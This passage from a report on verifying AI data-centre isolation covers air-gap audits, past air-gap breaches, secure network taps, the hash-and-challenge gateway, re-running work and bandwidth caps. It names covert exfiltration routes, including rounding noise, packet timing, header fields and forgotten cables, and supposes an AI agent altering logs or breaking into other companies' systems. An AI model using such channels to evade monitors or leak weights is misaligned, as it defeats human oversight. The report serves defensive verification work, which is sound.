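| Firewall | A working cable, with a device or program that blocks some traffic | A cable leading out of the room through the firewall | A changed rule, or a flaw in the firewall |
| Separate network segment | Shared equipment, set up to keep two networks apart | Cables from both networks meeting at the same box | A changed setting on that box |
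| Data diode | A link built to carry data one way only | A sender at one end and a receiver at the other | A second link in the opposite direction |
| Air gap | None | Every data cable ending at a listed machine, and no working radio | Somebody plugging in a cable |

A test program inside the room can't be used to distinguish a firewall from an air gap, because its attempt to reach the internet fails in both cases. The same test can be badly misleading with a data diode. Ordinary internet connections need a reply, so the attempt fails even when the diode lets data out and blocks only incoming data.

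The auditor also needs to know which way data can flow through a diode. A power plant worried about intruders might install one that only lets data out. An AI company that wants to stop a model from sending data out needs one that only lets data in, and even then people outside could send the model instructions. The auditor can confirm the direction by looking at the hardware. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow.

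If a cable is in place but switched off in software, the auditor should treat it like a firewall, because somebody could switch it on again without entering the room. A network can still be air-gapped if a cable leaves the building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, calls for an air-gapped network that may span several facilities. Encryption devices from two suppliers would protect the lines between facilities. The auditor has to follow each line to its far end and inspect that building too.

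### How isolated networks have failed

The most common failure may be a forgotten connection. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in May 2011, Sean McGurk, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, said that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found the networks that controlled industrial equipment to be separate from the office networks. On average they found 11 direct connections, and in extreme cases up to 250. McGurk told FedScoop that some were as innocuous as a printer that both networks shared to save time and money.

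These figures are old, and the companies had volunteered for the assessments, so they may not be typical. Some companies may never have thought their networks were separate. Even so, an auditor should probably expect to find at least one link that isn't on the operator's diagram.

People also carry data across a gap. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that an infected flash drive caused "a significant compromise" of the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, said somebody in the Middle East had used the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. According to CHDS, a US centre for homeland-security studies, he added that until then the department hadn't thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service for the malware, known as Agent.btz,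 but Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that others involved were sceptical. The dispute matters little to an inspector, because the drive crossed the gap either way.

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malware built for air-gapped networks and counted 17, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. About half could only bring data out, so the attackers had no way to send new commands in. Several had been active for years before anyone exposed them, and there are probably others nobody has found. Security companies detect much malware through automatic reports from their customers' machines, which air-gapped machines don't send.

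Later cases fit the pattern of long, quiet campaigns against governments. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* describes a group that attacked a South Asian embassy's air-gapped systems in Belarus in 2019. The group also targeted a government body in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024, using tools that could cross air gaps.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The journalist Kim Zetter, who told Congress about it in July 2025, explains in *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025) that the plant's systems were air-gapped, so the attackers needed an insider to bring the code in. It probably arrived in late 2007, and nobody discovered it until 2010. The malware recorded normal readings for weeks, then replayed them on the engineers' screens during the sabotage. Engineers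 who examined the code on the controllers saw a clean version. An inspector who relied on the plant's own displays would have found nothing wrong, but an independent instrument on the centrifuges might have shown the change in speed.

Maintenance staff and suppliers bring equipment across the gap with permission, which makes a problem harder to notice. One method ESET lists is hiding malware in a software installer that a legitimate user then runs. The Tuesday laptop in the example poses this kind of risk. It has to get its updates from somewhere, and if it has been online, it links the room to the internet with a delay.

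Researchers have shown that data can leave a computer without any network or removable drive, though ESET knew of no confirmed attack that used such a method.

### What an inspection covers

US nuclear plants offer a useful precedent because outsiders regularly inspect how well they isolate their critical systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends two inspectors and a specialist to each plant for a week every three years. Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10, Cybersecurity* (2026), the team chooses three critical systems and checks the physical and software boundaries around them, which may be firewalls, air gaps or one-way devices. The NRC lists five routes an attack might take: wired connections, wireless connections, physical access, portable media and the supply chain. An auditor can check the room with the 46 servers for the same five routes.

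The auditor starts with an inventory of every port and radio, recording what each port connects to or how the company has blocked it. If each server has six ports, the list has 276 entries. It should include the network port on each server's management controller and any Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile-phone hardware. Comparing the inventory with the manufacturer's parts list may reveal a radio that nobody at the company knew about. An inventory would have shown which computers at the Pentagon could accept a flash drive.

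Next, the auditor follows each cable by hand to its other end. It helps to trace the cables again from the walls, floor and ceiling, because one that enters the room may lead to a machine that isn't on the list. Tracing should have caught most of the connections that McGurk's teams reported. But a hurried inspector could have followed a cable from the industrial network to the shared printer, recorded the printer as a harmless accessory, and missed the second cable running from it to the office.

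Controls on media and visitors cover what people carry in and out. NRC inspectors check that only authorised people can use portable media with critical systems, and that the plant documents this use. For the 46 servers, the auditor could compare the company's register of drives with the servers' own records of devices plugged into them, and check both against the visitor log. A ban on moving drives between networks, enforced by blocked ports, would probably have prevented the 2008 incident. It would have been weaker at Natanz, since an insider may have permission to enter and be willing to break the rules. Searching people at the door and requiring them to work in pairs would have been more likely to stop such an insider.

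NRC inspectors also check how a plant buys, tests and stores new equipment before installing it. The equivalent for the laptop that brings in updates every Tuesday is to keep it in the room permanently and bring in only the updates, on a drive that the auditor can examine. The laptop would then no longer connect to the internet outside the room, and the auditor would have only the drive to check each week. An infected installer might still get through if the supplier had been compromised.

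Finally, the auditor has to come back, because someone can plug in a cable the day after an inspection. Three years is a long interval between visits, since Stuxnet's whole undetected period at Natanz could have fallen within it.

### What the nuclear inspections have found

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) covers the programme at 55 plants. Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies, roughly three per inspection. These concern every kind of cybersecurity control, so they don't show how often an air gap failed. Some plants told the Inspector General that many findings resulted from unclear guidance, which inspectors interpreted differently. On one visit, auditors watched inspectors and plant staff disagree about how to evaluate particular controls.

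The Inspector General called the programme fundamentally robust, but it is getting smaller. Until 2026 the NRC inspected each plant every two years, with two contractors on the team. It now uses one contractor per team and does 19 inspections a year, down from 27. The NRC has 24 qualified inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience.

An auditor who suspects the operator of dishonesty would need to change these inspections in several ways. The NRC normally sends its first request for documents 120 days before a visit, and eight weeks before the visit it sends questions about the specific systems inspectors have chosen. This helps a cooperative plant prepare, but it would give a dishonest operator two months to remove a forbidden connection. Checking three systems is also a reasonable way to judge a plant's general competence, but one connection outside the sample is enough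 to make an air-gap claim false, and in a room with 46 servers the auditor can check everything.

Plants can also shorten their inspection by demonstrating their defences on a virtual copy of their network. This cuts the planned hours from about 70 to 45, plus up to 15 for watching the demonstration. The NRC requires the copy to match the real network reasonably well. For an air gap, the copy is a poor substitute for a visit because its builders can include only the connections they know about, so they would leave out a forgotten printer.

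### MIRI's plan for a data centre that may cheat

Tracing cables is much harder in a data centre with thousands of servers, especially if a hostile state owns the building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, examines that case in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper considers a future international agreement on what countries may use AI chips for. Inspectors would put network taps on the fibre-optic cables that carry data to and from the chips. The taps are useful only if nearly all the data passes through them, so every other way out has to be closed or very slow.

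MIRI assumes that the operator has agreed to monitoring but will exploit any gap where it is unlikely to be caught. This helps the inspectors a great deal because they need to catch the operator only once, whereas a defender in ordinary computer security loses after one mistake. The assumption would fail if the operator no longer cared about being caught, for example because it was about to leave the agreement.

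MIRI aims to limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second, not to stop every leak. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about three and a half years. The target therefore suits an agreement about training or running large models, which involves moving huge amounts of data. However, a message of 1,000 characters would take less than two seconds, and a password or a set of instructions for an AI agent can be shorter than that, so meeting the target wouldn't support a claim that nothing can leave the room.

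The calculation behind the defences is a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

> C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most data a channel can carry, in bits per second. B is the range of frequencies it uses, in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Inspectors can reduce C by weakening the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or by adding noise that the operator can't predict. To limit a channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, they would need to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures, built to a US intelligence specification, weaken certain radio signals by a factor of ten billion. But an enclosure for AI servers needs openings for cooling air, power and fibre, so it would be harder to seal that well. MIRI would compensate with noise, sensors that listen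 for hidden signals, guards and unannounced inspections.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight server racks. That is about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks, at $4 million each. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more. MIRI suggests that inspectors might sometimes take racks apart completely to look for hidden hardware, and ten racks would be worth $40 million.

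Such a search might also miss a small violation. If the operator had altered one rack in ten, and inspectors always recognised an altered rack, a random sample of ten racks would catch at least one about 65 per cent of the time. If the operator had altered one in a hundred, the chance would be just under 10 per cent.

MIRI expects that a guarded data centre could be defended well enough that cheating would not be worth the risk. It bases this on a three-week research project. MIRI acknowledges that nobody has yet built the system and tried to defeat it, and thinks the parties to an agreement would want to do so first. The price of the power filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand. MIRI is also unsure whether inspectors who took a server apart would find everything a capable state had hidden in it. It believes its list of possible channels is complete,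 but concedes that this is a strong claim and invites people to look for omissions, any one of which could undo the limit.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines the air gap with other measures, such as repeating some computations on independent hardware and wiping the chips' memory. An operator that got a little data past the enclosures would still have to do useful work despite the other measures.

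Whether an auditor needs any of this depends on the operator. ESET advises defenders to block the methods attackers have used before worrying about theoretical ones, and for a careless company that means drives and forgotten cables. ESET's findings are less reassuring about a state that owns the building, because the attackers in its review were mostly trying to get into somebody else's network, and a USB drive was enough. An operator whose drives and cables are being inspected has more reason to try something else. Ordinary certification may not help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that, except in classified settings, current standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals from equipment.

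### Which AI systems can be air-gapped

Most AI products can't be air-gapped, because they have to receive questions from people outside and send back answers. An operator could put one data diode on the path for questions and another on the path for answers, but together they form a two-way connection. The auditor of such a service has to monitor the links that stay open.

Diodes can still make those links simpler and easier to check. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes data centres that would answer requests while using diodes and strict internal partitions to protect their models from the most capable states. RAND believes that companies could build these centres today with proven technology, and recommends that they start on detailed designs and prototypes. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical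 access would make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

NIST's July 2026 draft guidance on AI data centres, quoted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, also treats air gaps as a selective measure. It includes "sometimes physical air-gapping" among the protections for sensitive data.

A true air gap is possible when the users are inside it too. Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal runs its model on the device itself, so it can answer the user without an outgoing link. Government agencies with isolated networks can do the same on a larger scale by running the model on their own servers. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* advertises software for protecting AI on such networks. This suggests there is a market, but a sales page is weak evidence of how any agency has set up its systems. F5 delivers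 software updates across the gap, so an agency that buys the software also has a regular delivery to inspect.

Tests of unreleased models are also well suited to an air gap, since the models don't have to answer customers. The company with the 46 servers could run its hacking tests in an air-gapped room if it kept a copy of the model there. It would then have to protect the model's weights in a second place, and staff would have to carry the results out by hand.

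## Recording traffic with independent network taps

An auditor monitoring the links that an AI service has to keep open needs a record of the traffic on them. The operator's software usually logs this traffic, but the log may have gaps, and an AI agent may be able to change it. A network tap is a separate device that copies the signals passing through the cable. An intruder with full control of the servers can change the log but can't remove anything from the tap's copy without access to the tap as well.

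### What a tap can record

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, distinguishes between passive and active taps in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. On an optical fibre, a passive tap can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes to the auditor. It runs no software and can't change the traffic, though it weakens the signal a little. An active tap receives the traffic and resends it, so it can delay or clean up packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, so a tap there has to be active.

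An active tap can also interrupt the service if it breaks. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs might earn $100,000 a day from its answers, so operators will want taps at least as reliable as the network around them.

Stock exchanges already use taps to establish who sent what and when. According to MIRI, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp traffic on its network. Cankaya considers this a strong precedent because some traders try to hide their behaviour and regulators need complete records. But the exchange runs the network and has little reason to defeat its own taps, whereas whoever runs the network in an AI data centre may be the party under suspicion.

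The 46 servers described earlier have only one permanent connection, which goes to a model's API. If the auditor puts a tap on that line, any packet addressed to another destination is evidence of a breach. The tap can't replace the connection tests, though, because the agreed claim counts any open route as a breach, and a tap records only routes that somebody uses. It also misses the laptop that an engineer plugs in every Tuesday. If the tap loses power for two hours, those two hours count as unverified.

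The auditor may also want to know what the packets contain, since data could leave inside messages to a permitted address. Few companies would let an outsider keep a full copy of their traffic, which may include trade secrets and customers' questions. A tap that gives the auditor only hashes avoids this problem.

### One packet's path through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device of this kind, called a Secure Gateway Device. The paper assumes that the operator may try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, and that the auditor may try to steal the operator's secrets. Neither would trust a chip supplied by the other, so the design contains no processor that both have to trust.

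The gateway sits on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Usually, incoming traffic passes through a machine that removes its encryption, then through the gateway, and then to the servers. Outgoing traffic takes the reverse route. The gateway therefore handles readable data in both directions, and the servers have no other connection to the outside.

Suppose a customer greets a chatbot, and a server generates "Hello" as the first word of the reply. The service adds about 200 bytes of formatting and sends the word as one packet. At the gateway, the packet first reaches a clean-up stage called an active warden. The packet's header contains its address and several numbers the sender can choose, and an operator could hide a message in those choices. The warden replaces the numbers with random ones and sets unused space to zero. It also keeps a table of the replacements so the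 customer's next message still reaches the right server.

If either party chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two parties generate them together. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both have committed, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them. For example, if the operator's device picked 0110 and the auditor's picked 1011, they might write a 1 wherever the digits differ, which gives 1101. Neither device can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number. The numbers used in practice are much longer, and the devices prepare them in bulk so that packets don't have to wait.

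The gateway then holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, since the timing of packets could also carry a message. A hash processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the packet's contents, usually together with those of many other packets. It leaves out the header, which the warden rewrites. The packet continues to the customer, while the hash goes to the auditor on a separate fibre. If a hash covered only a word or two, the text would be easy to guess, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

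The operator needs to know that nothing except hashes reaches the auditor. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent, which it can compare with hashes that it computes from its own data. The same method works in the other direction:

| Part of the gateway | What could go wrong | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Warden that rewrites headers | It hides a message in the numbers it writes | Both compare its output with the random numbers they generated together |
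| Auditor's hash processor | It sends the operator's secrets to the auditor | The operator receives a copy of its output and recomputes the hashes |
| Operator's stage for re-timing the hashes | It changes or drops hashes | The auditor's processor receives a copy of what the stage sends on |

Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap doesn't send its own timestamps because, as MIRI points out, their last digits could carry hidden information.

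The splitters are the parts that both sides have to trust, and they are made of fused glass, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. Chips are much harder to inspect. MIRI cites research in which a malicious change made during manufacture was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

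### Demanding the original data later

After a month, the auditor has a long list of hashes and can't tell what data any of them represents. The operator has the original data, and each hash is a commitment to it, so the auditor can pick a hash and demand the data behind it.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 fall under the next hash. If the auditor challenges the first hash, the operator has to reproduce the contents of all 150 packets exactly and in order. The operator fails if it has lost the data or changed a single character.

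The operator keeps a manifest, a record of which hashes belong to which piece of work, so that it can find the right data. It can also give the auditor a version with general labels, such as "file download" for one range of hashes. The labels help the auditor decide what to challenge, but they are the operator's claims until somebody checks them.

In the wider system that Cankaya sets out for MIRI, a challenge sends the data to a closed facility inside the operator's data centre, not to the auditor. The facility has its own air gap and contains at least three small clusters of computers. The operator trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. The clusters use different hardware and software so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

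The auditor sends the chosen hashes into the facility over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data. Each cluster separately checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, re-runs the declared work, and checks the work against the agreed rules, such as allowing only approved models to run. The clusters compare their results, and an answer leaves the facility only if the results match. If the clusters found no problem, the answer may just repeat the auditor's chosen hashes. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

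An auditor of the 46 servers could use a simpler version. The two sides might agree on one question, such as whether a sample of messages on the API line contained only test instructions and the model's replies. The auditor would learn the answer but not the contents of the tests.

The facility puts the operator at risk because it processes model weights and customers' messages on machines that the auditor supplied. Leaking even a few bits could matter, and a machine could reveal one bit by failing on purpose, so MIRI wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. The facility might need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than an entire data centre.

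MIRI's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let the operator prove, without revealing the private data, that a particular computation produced a result. The auditor's machines would not have to process the data at all. But generating these proofs is slow, and one system MIRI cites took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. MIRI thinks such proofs may still become practical, because the operator would have to prove only a random sample of its work.

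### Re-running the work that produced the traffic

A matching hash shows that the operator has handed over the original data, but the operator may still be lying about where the data came from. For example, it could label the results of a secret project as a chatbot's answer. The closed facility can test this by giving the declared model the same question. If the model produces the same answer, the declared work accounts for the traffic.

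However, two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. AI chips do enormous numbers of such additions, in an order that depends on details like how many customers' requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and then the rest of the answer.

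If the auditor accepts small differences as rounding, an operator could hide data in them. Earlier research cited by Cankaya and colleagues reduced this hidden capacity to about 0.1 bits per token, less than 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could still leak 40 million bits per second, enough for an operator that controlled every answer to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues rank hiding data in legitimate messages far above the other leaks that would remain through the gateway.

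The best remedy would be to make re-runs exact. MIRI argues that the facility can reproduce a computation exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The AI company DeepSeek has also published software that keeps results the same at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. This is good reason to think exact re-runs are possible, but an auditor would need to see them work with the operator's own software. Cankaya's program for imitating a GPU's rounding on other hardware is a proof of concept that he hasn't yet made efficient.

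Re-running large models quickly also requires powerful chips, which the auditor may not trust. MIRI proposes using two machines. A simple trusted machine sends the question to a fast untrusted one, withholding the operator's claimed answer so that the fast machine can't copy it. The trusted machine then compares the two answers.

Re-runs do less to control what enters the building. Customers can write almost anything in their questions, so an operator could hide instructions for its servers in ordinary requests. The gateway doesn't limit this. It could in principle reword incoming questions while keeping their meaning, but Cankaya and colleagues leave this idea for future research and warn that it could make the answers worse.

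### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

MIRI's overall plan is to record everything and check only random samples. Like MIRI's air-gap defences, the plan assumes that the operator will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call this kind of operator a covert adversary. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a secret project would be worth $1 billion to an operator and exposure would cost it $20 billion, any chance of detection above 5 per cent should be enough to deter it.

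A small number of random checks can reach that level. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic the data centre handled. Because the operator has already committed to the data, the auditor can recheck old records later with better software, and the operator can't know how good those checks will be. Disabling the taps wouldn't help the operator, because the auditor would notice that the hashes had stopped. The operator would have to make the taps produce believable false hashes.

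MIRI acknowledges that a state could practise attacks on a secret copy of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably. The attack would then have to get past every layer of defence each time. A cheater may also be able to blame a failed check on a technical fault, which weakens the deterrent unless the parties have agreed how to investigate such failures.

As an optional extra check, the auditor could ask a server for a random part of the data it supposedly holds in memory and time the reply. A server that had to fetch the data from elsewhere should take longer. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

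The argument is most convincing for a government or company that has a lot to lose from exposure. It is weaker for an AI agent acting against an honest operator, because the agent may not care about being caught. Random checks also happen after the data has left. If agents are breaking into another company's systems, finding out three weeks later is too late, so a sandbox's auditor would want the tap to raise an alarm as soon as a packet went to an unlisted address.

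### Storage, speed and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. In their worst case, every token travels in its own packet and has its own hash. The auditor would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the operator 1,260 petabytes of original data. They estimate that hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing 150 packets together, as in the earlier example, would reduce the auditor's storage to less than 1.5 petabytes.

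The same data centre would send out about 40 gigabytes per second. By the paper's figures, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) costing about $4,000 could hash that much using roughly an eighth of its capacity.

Cankaya estimates that the parts for tapping the outer links of a 200,000-GPU data centre would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the traffic he expects. That is about 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre built with similar equipment. This hundredfold margin is useful because nobody has published a detailed breakdown of the traffic that leaves a large AI data centre. But the figure covers only parts, and guards, inspections and the closed facility could easily cost more.

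Cankaya and colleagues expect a first demonstration of the gateway to take a small team of engineers a few months, with the parts costing less than the staff. It would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the records. The estimate seems plausible, but making the gateway resist a hostile state would require much more testing.

### What engineers have built

The gateway is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, some 8,000 times slower than the designers' 100,000-GPU example would require. The designers argue that specialised hardware can close the gap, and other engineers have built several parts separately. Researchers at Rice University, for instance, turned a programmable network switch into a warden that cleans up headers and timing at 100 billion bits per second, but they assumed that a single party would own and trust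 the device. According to MIRI, nobody has yet built a warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA, which would leave less software to attack.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is working on a larger pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The firm compares the results using DiFR, a method that allows for small differences between runs. It is also working on packet hashing and tap design. The announcement gives no measurements of speed, lost packets or success in catching false records, so it is not evidence that the system works.

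Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo, in its own assessment of the field, found significant progress on the algorithms but graded several practical tasks "not on track". These include making sure that taps are correctly installed, securing the computers that re-run the work, and physical security. Independent experts had not started trying to defeat the re-running systems.

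Lucid Computing, a startup, is trying to fill that last gap with a testbed of two servers containing 16 GPUs. Unlike the gateway, its network device would commit to measurements of the traffic without keeping the contents. Lucid wants the device to detect traffic above an approved volume. A government-funded research institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This should produce better evidence than a demonstration run by the builders. Lucid expects the work to take 18 months and says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 GPUs.

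### Links outside the taps and the need for guards

The gateway design works only if every route out of the building passes through a gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody has already established this, which in practice requires an air-gap inspection of everything except the tapped links. In the room with 46 servers, data could leave through a single management controller if its network port were connected to a maintenance network, even if the tap on the API line recorded everything that crossed that line.

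Taps on the outer links also can't detect secret work inside the building until its results leave. Cankaya suggests adding taps between the chips, which for optical links would add an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the data centre's cost. These taps would record random samples, because the chips exchange too much traffic to record in full. Taps placed only between large groups of chips could miss an entire leading-edge training run. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 AI chips, and Cankaya notes that a company could complete such a run inside one group. Within a rack, chips often communicate over copper links, and tapping those would probably require the equipment makers' help.

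Stronger privacy protection can also make the auditor's job harder. If data is encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the operator normally has to save the keys so that the closed facility can read the data later. Some trusted execution environments don't give even the operator access to their keys, so the operator couldn't answer a challenge. Cankaya expects encrypted links between chips to become more common and wants the checking methods to allow for them.

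Guards are necessary because a technician who can reach the tap may be able to run a new fibre around it. MIRI wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps and everyone who enters, along with random inspections of the splitters. It doesn't think seals and cameras alone will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future. Several basic questions remain open, including how to install the taps securely, who should supply their power, and how a tap could raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't block.

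## Measuring bandwidth caps and other hardware limits

Tapping a data centre's network and re-running its work could show what produced the traffic, but this needs guards, a closed facility and equipment that engineers are still developing. An auditor with a narrower question may need to measure only the amount of traffic. For example, if the auditor wants to know whether a company is training a large model or just using one, a limit on interconnect bandwidth could let the company use the model but make training too slow to be worthwhile.

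### Why training moves more data than use

To train a large model, companies usually run many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips. Each copy reads different text and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how that parameter should change. Before the next step, the copies have to average their gradients, so each group sends and receives about as much data as the whole model contains. Copies that answer customers' questions don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each receives and sends text, at a few bytes per word.

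Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 1.342 terabytes (TB). They assume that a training step takes ten seconds, and that a node (a group of closely linked chips) has 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens per second when the model is in use:

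> Training: 2 × 1.342 TB ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second
>
> Use: 72 × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Rounded to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, these figures imply that training needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth per node. Step times vary considerably, and many GPUs handle fewer tokens than this. Even if one of the figures were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be wide.

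### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried the idea on real hardware, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They connected two nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, with a single Ethernet link. Software on each node counted the bytes crossing the link, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds.

| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Further training of two existing language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s on average |
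| Answering text prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Low-communication training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Almost nothing, with occasional spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s between nodes, since all three kinds of use stayed below that once the model was running. They also set an alert for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour.

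Image generation comes close to these limits. The peaks near 700 KB/s came from one request every two seconds, so a busier service would probably need a higher cap. A node that sustained the peak rate for an hour would transfer about 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert. The cap also looks too low for a large node, since the estimate for 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 was 1.4 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster, and they expect an operator with unusual needs to negotiate different ones.

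A node must load the model before it can answer queries, and in the experiment this transfer exceeded the bandwidth cap. An auditor could allow occasional bursts or apply the cap to average traffic over a longer period. A stricter option is to route the weights through a server the auditor trusts, which would check that they belong to an approved model before passing them on. Loading moves data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training. The auditor would still need to monitor this exception closely, because the operator could use the open link for something else.

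The last row of the table shows an attempt to train with less traffic, using a method called DiLoCo. Each node trains alone for many steps, 500 in this test, before the nodes combine their results. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alert still triggered because each exchange produced a spike far above 1 MB/s.

That result supports the alert more than the cap. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 116 days to cross the link, but DiLoCo's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. A larger model would have more to send and would take longer, but the example shows that a better training method can remove much of a cap's effect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that further advances may allow training below the limit.

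They are also unsure about training methods that need less traffic, and leave two of them for later research. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, so most of the work looks like ordinary use. The other is LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the parameters. A cap between nodes also doesn't limit training that fits inside one node. Four GPUs are a poor model of a commercial service that may spread one AI model over dozens.

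### Who controls the meter

The meter in the experiment ran as software on what would be the operator's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", because the operator would control both the measurement and the report. Under their proposed procedure, the auditor supplies the software and sets the threshold. The operator installs the software and vouches that it covers every link and that the readings are genuine. In the weakest version, the auditor has only the operator's promise. Hardware attestation could strengthen that assurance, but a signed reading still covers only the links that the software measures. The prototype left out management networks and any other network ports.

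Software that reports how much data moved, without recording the contents, may be enough for a careless operator or a company that wants to show good faith. It would take an engineering team perhaps a couple of weeks to set up. An auditor who suspects the operator of cheating needs a meter that the operator can't alter.

Amodo, the engineering firm working on network taps, has built a prototype that caps the traffic of each tray (a removable unit in a server rack) using data processing units (DPUs), according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. DPUs are small computers that handle network traffic separately from the server's main processor, so someone who takes over the server's operating system doesn't automatically control the cap.

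How separate the DPU is from the server depends on the installation. AMD describes one arrangement in which its Salina DPU sits in line with the network cable and takes only power from the server. The server needs no driver for it, and staff manage it over the network. Amodo may have set theirs up differently. Even in AMD's arrangement, whoever has the management login can presumably raise the cap, so the auditor would want to control that login. The auditor would also want to inspect the cabling for a route around the device.

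Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests that two parties who distrust each other could each build a limiter and install both on the same cable. This works better for a cap than for most measurements because data has to pass through both devices, so the lower cap applies. A rigged limiter can slow the traffic but can't raise its speed above the other's cap. Each party would still have to check that the other's device wasn't copying data or sending it elsewhere.

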